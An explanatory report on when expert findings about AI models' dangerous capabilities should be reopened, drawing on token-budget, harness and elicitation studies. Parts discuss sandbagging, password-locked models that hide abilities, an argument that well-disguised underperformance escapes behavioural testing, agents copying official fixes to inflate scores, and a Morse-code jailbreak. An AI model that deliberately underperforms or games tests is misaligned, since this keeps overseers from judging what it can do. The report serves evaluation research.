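# Reopening AI capability findings when new elicitation methods reveal more capability

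## What is a capability finding, and why can it be wrong?

A capability finding is a formal conclusion by an expert body on whether an AI model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Most AI governance proposals for limiting dangerous systems need some way to identify the models that call for special care, and testing is the obvious method. But a later test of the same model can show a higher level of ability, which matters a good deal when legal duties depend on the result.

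Suppose a treaty imposes duties on any model that can complete hacking tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. The treaty's experts test a model, estimate that it can manage tasks of about 40 minutes, and clear it. Some months later, another team tests the same model on the same tasks and estimates about 4 hours. The team changed only how much text the model may read and write before the test stops.

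The treaty, the two-hour line and the months in between are invented, but the two estimates are real. They come from *More compute, more capability*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced AI. Both are time horizons, meaning the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate (here 80%). The lower estimate is for a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and the higher is for a limit of 50 million. Tokens are the short pieces of text, a word or less, that a model reads and writes. AISI derived both estimates by fitting a curve to success rates, so each is approximate.

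### Models, thresholds and elicitation

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Training sets the program's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of those weights at one point in training. Two checkpoints can share a name. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. A finding about "Mythos Preview" would have left it unclear which checkpoint had passed or failed. A finding therefore needs to name a checkpoint, and a new checkpoint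 needs a new finding. The question of reopening a finding arises only when someone tests the same weights again with better methods.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers duties under a rule or treaty, as the two-hour line does. Thresholds are a proxy for risk, which is much harder to measure. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, gives the example of a system that could substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, an ability that a regulator might treat as an unacceptable risk in itself.

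Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* defines it as experiments that "unlock or enhance" a model's latent abilities after training, so that evaluators can best understand what the model can do. Elicitation takes four main forms.

- Prompting changes the instructions. An evaluator might ask the model to split a task into steps before it starts.
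- Scaffolding puts software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. With a command line, for instance, the model can run its own code and read the error messages.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further on additional data, such as worked solutions to similar tasks.
- A larger token budget lets the model read and write more on each task before the test stops, say 50 million tokens in place of 2.5 million.

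AISI's own list of techniques also includes picking the best of several answers and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It omits fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so one can argue that a fine-tuned model is no longer the one the experts cleared. The phrase "unlock or enhance" raises the same problem, because a method that unlocks an ability reveals something the model already had, while a method that enhances one may have supplied it.

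The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measured and what a better-elicited test of the same model would measure. In the two-hour example, the gap is at least 3 hours and 20 minutes, and it may be larger because nobody has shown that the gains stop at 50 million tokens.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure shows only that one way of asking did not work. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, base their argument on this difference and add that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's capabilities as well as possible.

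Write s(e) for a model's score under an elicitation method e, and C for the best score anyone could get from it by any method. C cannot be smaller than s(e), because e is one of those methods. So if s(e) reaches the threshold, C does too, but if s(e) falls short, C may or may not reach it. This is what evaluators mean when they call a below-threshold score a lower bound. Barnett and Thiergart give an older example in which GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the memory flaws in a security benchmark until another team gave it a new scaffold, after which it could exploit 71% on a single attempt.

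That argument is questionable because it assumes that the test is sound, so that any success is real, and because "anyone, by any method" includes everyone from an amateur with a chatbot to an intelligence service with its own data centre. For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators need to consider only what people could elicit, which lowers C to a level that a test might approach. They don't think this limit applies to a system that acts on its own against its developers' wishes, because it might use abilities that no evaluator found.

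A lower bound is not in itself a sign of hidden danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper that takes catastrophic risk seriously, says that gaps in evaluation "create uncertainty; they do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists." Some failures are also better evidence of a model's limits than others. If the success rate stops climbing as evaluators raise the token budget, that is some evidence of a limit. AISI found this on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, where every model levelled off within its usual budget. If the rate is still climbing when the test ends, as it was on AISI's hacking tasks, the result mostly reflects where the evaluators stopped. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a timeout or a cap on the number of turns can also produce a plateau unrelated to the model, so evaluators should check for these even when the curve is flat.

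Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failed evaluation is not, on its own, strong evidence that a model lacks an ability. That seems right for a single run at a single budget, but too strong for a long series of varied attempts that all fall well short of the threshold, at least where the worry is ordinary misuse. In either case, the score means little without the conditions that produced it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, treats a capability claim that omits those conditions as a claim only about a testing configuration.

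### Three conclusions an expert body can reach

Because successes and failures carry different weight, "above" and "below" are not mirror images, and an expert body has three conclusions to choose from.

It can conclude that the model was shown to be above the threshold. In the two-hour example the 4-hour result supports this.

The 40-minute result supports only the conclusion that the model was not shown to be above the threshold. In the strict sense, a below-threshold finding is a conclusion of this kind.

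Or it can conclude that the model was shown to be below the threshold, which requires positive reasons to think that no relevant person could get it there. For the two-hour line, these might include a success curve that flattens early, failures under several unrelated scaffolds, failed attempts at fine-tuning, and some reason to believe that the model was not holding back. An earlier paper, *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), examines the assumptions behind such confidence. Evaluators commonly test for an easier "precursor" ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. This approach works only if the gap between the two, in time and in computing power, is wide enough for somebody to notice the first and act before the second arrives.

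It is doubtful that anyone can reach this last conclusion at present. *The Singapore Consensus* says that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour." That seems about right for a leading model that scores somewhat below the threshold. It is probably too pessimistic as a claim about every model, since nobody seriously thinks a small model from several years ago could run a two-hour intrusion.

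A finding that a model is "below threshold" usually means only that testers did not get it to do something dangerous. A minister who reads the experts' finding will reasonably conclude that the model cannot do it.

The weak conclusion also doesn't settle what should happen next. A rule can let a model go ahead unless someone shows that it is dangerous, or hold it back until someone shows that it is not. Some companies already lean towards the second approach. Bengio and colleagues describe several developers that released new models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. One company's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires deeper testing, with more elicitation, whenever preliminary tests "cannot rule out" hazardous proficiency. A treaty that took this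 approach would have less need to reopen its findings, because weak tests would clear fewer models. It would also burden the developers of many harmless models, who would object. Reopening is most pressing under the first, more permissive rule.

### Four ways to get a below-threshold finding wrong

The most familiar cause of a wrong finding is weak elicitation. The tasks were fair and the model had the ability, but the evaluators did not find the prompt, tool or training data that would have brought it out. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, notes that this has happened in numerous cases, with the missed ability sometimes found long after a model's release. The study tests which techniques can recover an ability from models deliberately trained to hide it unless the prompt contains a password. *The Singapore Consensus* describes an odder case from real use, in which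 people discovered after release that a system would reliably give bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. That was as much a failure of safeguards as of testing, but it shows how strange an effective prompt can be. Later elicitation corrects errors of this kind directly.

A finding can also understate capability because the token budget was too small. Unlike with weak elicitation, evaluators can fix this simply by letting the same method run longer. AISI found that the number of tokens a task needs grows with the time it would take a skilled person, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. It roughly estimates that an hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so a cap of 2.5 million cuts tasks off at about the lengths that matter for a two-hour threshold. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, illustrates what this means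 for regulation with a hypothetical model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, which could move it across a threshold. The evidence comes mainly from hacking tasks, and AISI cautions that the pattern may not hold for all software engineering. Where it does hold, this error is also the easiest to foresee, since evaluators can see that the success rate was still rising when they stopped.

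A finding can also be wrong because of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, perhaps to avoid restrictions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Europe's AI Code of Practice requires signatories to use methods that minimise both sandbagging and under-elicitation. Later elicitation can catch some sandbagging. Fine-tuning a model on known solutions may bring out an ability it was withholding, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only where people have solutions to train on, so it fails for attacks nobody has thought of yet.

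*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that no evaluator who looks only at behaviour could detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model. A model that draws all the evaluator's distinctions between inputs, and more, can in principle work out which inputs look alike to the evaluator and answer as though they looked alike to it too. A model that draws fewer distinctions cannot pass for a more capable one in this way, because it must give the same answer where the evaluator expects two different ones. Testing can therefore show that a model lacks an ability, but it cannot reveal an ability that the model hides well enough. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its proof covers only telling inputs apart, which is necessary for an ability but not sufficient. The proof also assumes that the model can compute whatever replies the disguise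 requires. The experiments the paper cites used models that researchers had fine-tuned to imitate weaker ones, and even those did so only approximately. They do not show that models do this unprompted. An expert body might therefore correct a finding after catching a model that sandbags clumsily, but it could not treat a failure to catch sandbagging as proof of honesty.

Test error can arise when the tasks are poor stand-ins for the dangerous activity or the grader rejects correct answers. Mahran cites work in which replacing the grader changed a score even though the model's answers stayed the same, and *The Singapore Consensus* finds that existing benchmarks and audits often have weak validity, meaning that they do not measure what they claim to measure. Test error can also make a score too high, as when a model has seen the test questions during training. More elicitation does not fix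 a test that marks right answers wrong; evaluators have to mark the answers again or build a better test. The distinction may also matter to lawyers, because a body that used a broken test made a mistake at the time, whereas a body that used the best methods then available did not, even if better methods later revealed more capability.

### Final, revisable or expiring

A treaty could make its findings final, revisable or temporary. If they were final, the 40-minute finding would protect that checkpoint for good. Courts do something similar under *res judicata*, the principle that the same parties may not litigate again a matter that a court has finally decided. If they were revisable, the finding would stand until somebody brought decisive new evidence, such as the 4-hour result, and persuaded the body to look again. If they were temporary, the finding would lapse on a set date unless fresh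 tests renewed it. Revision depends on somebody finding the better method and having a reason to report it. Expiry avoids this problem, but it helps only if the new tests are better than the old ones. A second run at 2.5 million tokens would very likely produce 40 minutes again.

No treaty body makes capability findings yet, although there are draft treaties that would create one. National institutes such as AISI test models, but not under a treaty. The closest thing to an international expert judgment is the *International AI Safety Report*. More than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations contributed to it, and Bengio and colleagues say explicitly that it does not prescribe what anyone should do. Any claim about how the law of finality would treat a capability finding is therefore an argument from analogy with courts and other expert bodies.

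## How much more can later testing get out of the same model?

Reopening findings is worthwhile only if later tests can change them by a lot. In several 2026 studies, researchers kept a model's weights fixed and changed only the software around it or the number of tokens it could use. Some studies found very large gains, and others found almost none.

### Two harnesses for the same puzzle games

The largest gains come from ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games made by ARC Prize. A player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by making moves. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with the number people needed, so it loses marks for unnecessary moves even when it finishes a game.

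OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's official harness (or scaffold) and 38.3% with OpenAI's own harness. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

GPT-5.6 Sol writes private reasoning before each move, and the official harness deleted that reasoning as soon as the model had moved. On the next turn the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages whenever the record grew past 175,000 characters, so in a long game the model could no longer see its first moves. OpenAI's harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of dropping it (compaction). The model then needed only about a sixth as many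 output tokens, presumably because it no longer had to rediscover the rules before every move.

OpenAI had an interest in a better score, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. Leaving them out makes sense for ranking models but not for finding out what a model can do, since OpenAI's own products run with both settings on, and anyone who wanted to misuse the model could turn them on too.

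Reading transcripts did not quickly show why GPT-5.6 Sol was failing. ARC Prize had already reviewed 160 replays and reasoning traces from two other models in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and OpenAI's researchers began by examining GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts the same way. They saw the model dwell on each move without making progress, and they found the cause only when they looked at the harness. An expert body that reads failed attempts without knowing what the harness deletes could easily mistake a model held back by its harness for a weak one.

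In September 2026 ARC Prize ran both kinds of harness itself, on a newer OpenAI model and a separate, semi-private set of games. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that its Standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to keep, while its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long histories. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, at different settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts. With both harnesses at the highest setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

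ARC Prize tested six effort settings with each harness, and the results show that a flattening curve can be a poor guide to a model's limit. With the Standard harness, the three highest settings gave 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7%. From those shrinking gains alone, an evaluator might guess that the model would top out at around 70%. With the Provider Adapter, the model never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning effort set to none, so the flattening came mostly from the harness. Higher spending doesn't explain the difference, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run about $26,000.

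### Larger token budgets on hacking tasks

AISI's hacking suite contains 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must break into a system to obtain a hidden string of text. McFadyen and colleagues report results for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model made five attempts at every task, with a simple scaffold and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The model found out whether each answer was right and could submit another if it was wrong.

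The researchers do not need a separate test for each smaller budget. They record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, and then calculate the score at any budget t:

S(t) = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ t)

Here N is the number of attempts, sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and κᵢ is the number of tokens the model had used when it succeeded. The term 1(κᵢ ≤ t) is 1 if the success came within the budget t and 0 if it came later. Cutting the record at 2.5 million tokens therefore counts every later success as a failure.

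This sum can never fall as t grows, so only how steeply the curve rises and whether it stops rising are informative. The method may also slightly understate what the model can do with a small budget, since a model that knew it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster.

Success rates on the hacking tasks rose steeply with larger budgets. AISI found that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points, and that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. All ten models in the paper by McFadyen and colleagues were still improving at 50 million tokens. Irregular, a company that worked with AISI on the first of these experiments, found continued gains on its own private tasks, where it limited models to 1,000 turns instead of limiting tokens. AISI adds that the samples were too small to estimate the true success rates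 precisely.

A longer test gave a similar result. The Last Ones is a simulated corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. According to AISI, no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues report on five models with up to 100 million tokens each, three of which were still making progress when the tokens ran out. The other two levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed unable to get any further, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

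AISI says that until late 2025 many models plateaued quickly when given extra tokens, because they lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. Newer models make better use of a long run, so a finding based on a small token budget is probably less reliable for a new model than for an old one.

### The two-hour example

The figures in the two-hour example, about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours at 50 million, come from these experiments. AISI does not name the model.

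To see how much depends on the exact budget, suppose that the horizon grew as a steady power of the budget between those two points. A budget 20 times larger gave a horizon 6 times longer, which works out as

horizon ≈ 40 minutes × (budget / 2.5 million)^0.6

The model would then cross the two-hour threshold at about 16 million tokens. Even an evaluator who had quadrupled the original budget to 10 million would have measured about 90 minutes and still cleared the model. These estimates assume a smooth curve, and the real one could bend.

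The experts in the example could have chosen the 2.5-million-token cap in good faith, because AISI uses it too. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what leading models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon for them. The cap is sensible for tracking a trend but not for deciding that a model is safe to clear. A treaty body that borrowed this respected test without checking its purpose would make the mistake of using it for clearance.

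A better test need not have been expensive. When AISI ran its tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would total about $3,500. Testing a newer model might cost several times as much, but a treaty body could presumably still afford it. In this version of the example, the experts missed something they could have found at the time.

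The 4-hour estimate also has weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. If the human times were twice as long as they should be, the model's real horizon at the larger budget would be about two hours, right at the threshold. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. A 4-hour horizon is within the range of task lengths, but AISI's more recent estimate for the best current models, roughly 14 hours at 50 million tokens, is beyond it.

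### Where extra effort found little more

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside hacking, comparing scores at the usual budget in published tests with scores at a much larger one. Where published budgets varied, the table gives the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
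| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

On HealthBench, a budget about 600 times larger barely improved performance. The two software rows look similar, but that is less striking because the usual budgets there were already large. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software tasks by about 25%. How much extra tokens help with software therefore depends a good deal on the starting budget.

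The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when it was not. This kind of feedback is realistic for hacking, because someone trying to break into a computer usually finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for an open question in chemistry or history, where nobody is there to mark the answer.

HealthBench provides the best evidence that a model can stop improving before it uses up its token budget, but the evidence is mixed. Longer attempts did not help the models on these medical questions, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the same total budget among ten separate attempts, the average pass rate rose from 50% to 78%. That measure counts a question as passed if any of the ten attempts clears a fairly low bar, so the gain helps only users who can pick out the good answer, which a doctor might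 do but a worried patient probably couldn't.

The effect of a larger budget varies even within cybersecurity. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench, a benchmark of offensive hacking, rose with spending. On BOTS v1, where agents investigate attacks by searching security records, the best score did not come from the highest spending. Agents often made extra searches after they had already missed the key evidence. A plausible explanation from AISI for such differences is that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work.

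The evidence on scaffolds gives less reason to expect steady gains. METR is a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, and people often object that its plain scaffolds must understate what models can do. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tests this objection with two commercial scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models. METR compared them with its own plain scaffolds, which were ReAct, a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, and Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate each action.

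The commercial products, Claude Code and Codex, did not outperform the scaffolds METR compared them with. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% with GPT-5. Claude Code's performance had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR raised the limit to 32 million, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

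This result has limits too, because the tests had no user, while people normally use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes offered further help as if a user were there. The METR researcher also thought that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might do better, but doubted that it would more than double the horizon. A doubling matters less when tracking progress over several years, but it could take a model that scored 70 minutes past a two-hour threshold.

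Other comparisons of coding scaffolds mostly agree with METR's. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by no more than 8 points between scaffolds, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If a test has a tight token cap, a scaffold that uses more tokens would run out first and make the model look weaker.

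None of these comparisons means much without knowing how much scores vary by chance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, then repeated many of the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13% when they switched scaffolds, 13% when they repeated the same test, and 26% when they switched models. They calculate that a test with so few tasks would detect a real difference of 13 points only about half the time. If a cleared model scores slightly higher when retested, the most likely explanation may be chance.

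Liu and Han did find some differences between scaffolds. OpenCode, one of the three they tested, trailed the others by 8 to 9 points with one model, apparently because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply hit its length limit. With a different model, OpenCode led another scaffold by 14 points on the hardest tasks. They also cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

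These cases and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that large gains tend to appear when the original software hindered the model, for example by deleting its reasoning or cutting off its replies, and that replacing one working scaffold with another usually changes much less. If this rough rule is right, an expert body would do better to look for faults in its own set-up than to try every product on the market.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) fits the rule less neatly. Starace, an independent researcher, ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across scaffolds when Starace excluded attempts affected by a software fault, and by 14 points when those attempts counted as failures. Starace had predicted that the strongest models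 would depend less on their scaffolds, but on these questions the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the more elaborate scaffolds.

Starace's models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, so a scaffold with a separate planning step may have supplied planning that they would normally do themselves. The plain scaffold also had somewhat different tools. The result is still a reason not to assume that the elicitation gap will shrink as models improve.

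A higher score can also be misleading. Liu and Han found that in early runs with internet access, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the official fix from GitHub, a code-sharing site, in 71% of trials. They discarded those runs and cut off the network. An expert body that looked only at the total scores would have mistaken the copied fixes for a hidden ability.

### How much of this reaches published research

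An expert body may turn to the academic literature to check whether its own result looks too low, but papers often omit the information it would need. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor searched 112,303 records and identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested.

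Gringras and Salahshoor also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one available at the time, using Epoch AI's index of overall capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. But most papers did not state when the testing took place, so the audit estimated the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points.

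This lag differs from the elicitation gap because it compares older or cheaper models with better ones. A paper can have a large lag even if the researchers got everything possible out of the model they chose. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any tests, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

They do offer a calculation that shows how small shortfalls could compound. Suppose a test falls short in nine respects, such as prompting, tools and reasoning, and each shortfall leaves 95% of the model's performance. If the losses are independent, the test captures 0.95⁹, or about 63%, of what the model can do. At 90% each, it captures about 39%. They acknowledge that independence is doubtful, because good tools can make up for a poor prompt and more tokens for a crude scaffold.

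### From benchmark scores to treaty thresholds

The ARC-AGI-3 result shows how much capability testers can miss because of the harness they use. The benchmark consists of puzzle games that ARC Prize itself describes as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and goals, and mastering them does not in itself make a model dangerous.

AISI's hacking tasks are closer to what a treaty might regulate, but they are still substitutes for it. AISI says they cover only some of the skills relevant to real attacks. Its simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A model with a 4-hour horizon on these tasks might fail against a bank with a competent security team. A treaty could avoid this problem by defining its threshold as a score on the test itself, so that two hours means two hours on those tasks. It would then be clear when a model had crossed the threshold, but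 how the threshold relates to real danger would be a separate judgement.

These studies also do not provide a correction factor. At 50 million tokens, one model's horizon was 6 times its original estimate and the horizon at the frontier was about 7 times, but HealthBench scores hardly changed. An expert body therefore could not run a low-budget test and multiply the result by six, and it would have even less reason to do so for biology or persuasion, which none of these experiments covered.

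Another limitation is that the studies mostly compare methods that were available at around the same time, whereas the treaty question concerns methods that appear months after a finding. Researchers who find a large gain also have more reason to publish than those who find none, although null results do get published, as in METR and in Liu and Han. The studies show that a finding can change substantially, but not how often this happens. Measuring that would require retesting a sample of cleared models a year later with the methods that had appeared by then.

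## Does a new method reveal an ability or add one?

When a model scores higher on a retest with a new method, the experts' original finding was wrong only if the model already had the ability when they tested it. If the new method added the ability, their finding may have been correct. This difference could also decide whether a court would reopen the matter. The International Court of Justice, for example, revises a judgment only for a fact that already existed when it ruled.

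A new method reveals an ability if the model already had it when it was tested, and adds one if the method taught the model the ability or supplied it from outside. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction for prompts. It defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs, and as possessing one if it would do so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning a prompt that doesn't effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French-English dictionary is not.

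The answer depends on a choice as well as on facts. A model that translates well with a dictionary could have done so on the day the experts cleared it, if anyone had given it the dictionary. In that sense, every ability that shows up later was already there. To say that a method added something, we have to decide which kinds of help let the model work and which do the work for it. Greenblatt and colleagues rely on the word "reasonable" to make that distinction, and they acknowledge that their definition misses abilities that fine-tuning could easily bring out and that anyone with access to the weights could use.

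### From a better prompt to restricted data

Methods differ in how much they add to the task from outside the model. The last column below gives a rough presumption that the facts of a case could overturn.

| New method | What it brings | Presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompt | Clearer instructions | Revealed, unless the prompt contains the solution |
| Retained memory | The model's own earlier reasoning | Revealed |
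| More tokens | Time to keep working | Revealed |
| General tools | A command line or a web browser | Mostly revealed |
| Task-specific tools | Software that does part of the task | Depends on the part |
| Light fine-tuning | A few worked examples | Usually revealed |
| Heavy fine-tuning | Thousands of examples, or long practice | Usually added |
| Restricted data | Facts the model never had | Added |

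Retained memory clearly reveals an existing ability. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so its harness for the puzzle games only restored the conditions of training. The two-hour example is nearly as clear, because the weights and the scaffold stayed the same and the model wrote the extra text itself. On this account, the ability behind the 4-hour result already existed when the experts estimated 40 minutes.

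The lower rows are harder to classify because tools and fine-tuning vary so much. A tool might be a text editor or a finished program that breaks into a particular kind of server, and fine-tuning might use one example or a million.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort the same methods differently. They define "non-model gains" as improvements that don't come from pre-training or from a developer's standard training after it. Inference gain comes from using more computing power when the model runs. Systems gain comes from scaffolds, tools, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow use. Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer and testers did not have, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's private range for practising cyberattacks.

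A "non-model" gain doesn't always add an ability. Goemans and colleagues count extra tokens as a non-model gain, for example, but extra tokens mostly reveal abilities the model already had. Their distinction separates what a developer does in ordinary training from what anyone does afterwards. This is useful for deciding whom to regulate, but it doesn't settle whether an earlier finding was mistaken.

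Asset gain does closely fit the idea of an added ability. Goemans and colleagues cite earlier work in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. They admit that outsiders can hardly estimate the gain from secret data. A below-threshold finding might therefore be accurate for nearly everyone but wrong for one intelligence service with such data, and the expert body would have no way to know.

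One objection is that the base model still limits what any scaffold can achieve. Goemans and colleagues concede that many of the best-known successes used models at or near the frontier. One is Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and found a previously unknown software flaw. If the model sets the limit, an expert body can keep judging models and treat scaffolds as a detail.

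They answer that non-model gains let more people do something dangerous, even if the most dangerous things still need a frontier model. They cite a small Qwen model that matched the larger reasoning model o3-mini with a new technique for using more compute. They also mention DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, a developer that might carry less of the burden if regulators looked beyond models, although the team also wants developers to keep testing.

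The answer is fair, but much of the objection remains. It shows that a weak model can catch up with a stronger one, which matters if the threshold is well below what the best models can do, but not that a scaffold can get a weak model past a threshold that the best models have only just reached.

### Models that hide an ability on purpose

To find out which methods reveal abilities, researchers need a model they know has a hidden one. Natural examples are scarce, so Greenblatt and colleagues made their own. They trained a model on answers from a strong model when the prompt contained a password and from a much weaker model when it did not. The resulting password-locked model performed badly unless the prompt contained the password.

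The researchers can use the password to measure the model's real level, then try to reach that level without it. The natural score for an elicitation method is the share of the gap that it recovers:

share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (unlocked score − locked score)

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter gives the model much less information than a worked solution. Poor demonstrations recovered only part of the hidden performance, however many were used. Rewarding right answers, without any demonstrations, also recovered most of the hidden performance on some tasks, but this worked less well in mathematics because the locked model rarely got an answer right and so was rarely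 rewarded.

These locks may be easier to undo than natural ones. In a small experiment with toy functions, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as much data to unlock models locked from the start of training as to unlock models locked by later fine-tuning. As they note, fine-tuning also can't measure what tools, scaffolds or very large training runs would add.

*The Elicitation Game* compared a wider range of methods on password-locked models and on circuit-broken models, whose extra training disrupts their internal activity when they approach the withheld ability. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) summarise its results in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. On multiple-choice questions, prompting and fine-tuning brought out the ability, but activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On code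 generation, only fine-tuning worked. *The Elicitation Game* recommended relying on fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues have since revised the verdict on steering. They set an internal signal to the value it takes when the model answers honestly, instead of adding a fixed amount to it. As they moved the signal, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the signal passed a threshold, then jumped, which would explain why modest additions so often did nothing. Across 11 password-locked models, the method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. On models released with *The Elicitation Game*, it recovered 99% and 94% on two versions of Mistral 7B, but only 44% on Gemma 2 9B. It failed on circuit-broken models. For code, it worked on three specialised models, but Le and colleagues had built those themselves, and they don't claim that it would work against a harder lock.

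These experiments help distinguish revealed ability from added ability in a way that fine-tuning cannot. The edit writes the same fixed value for every question, so it carries no information about any particular answer and can hardly have taught the model biology or programming. If a model starts answering correctly after such an edit, it must already have contained the knowledge needed to answer.

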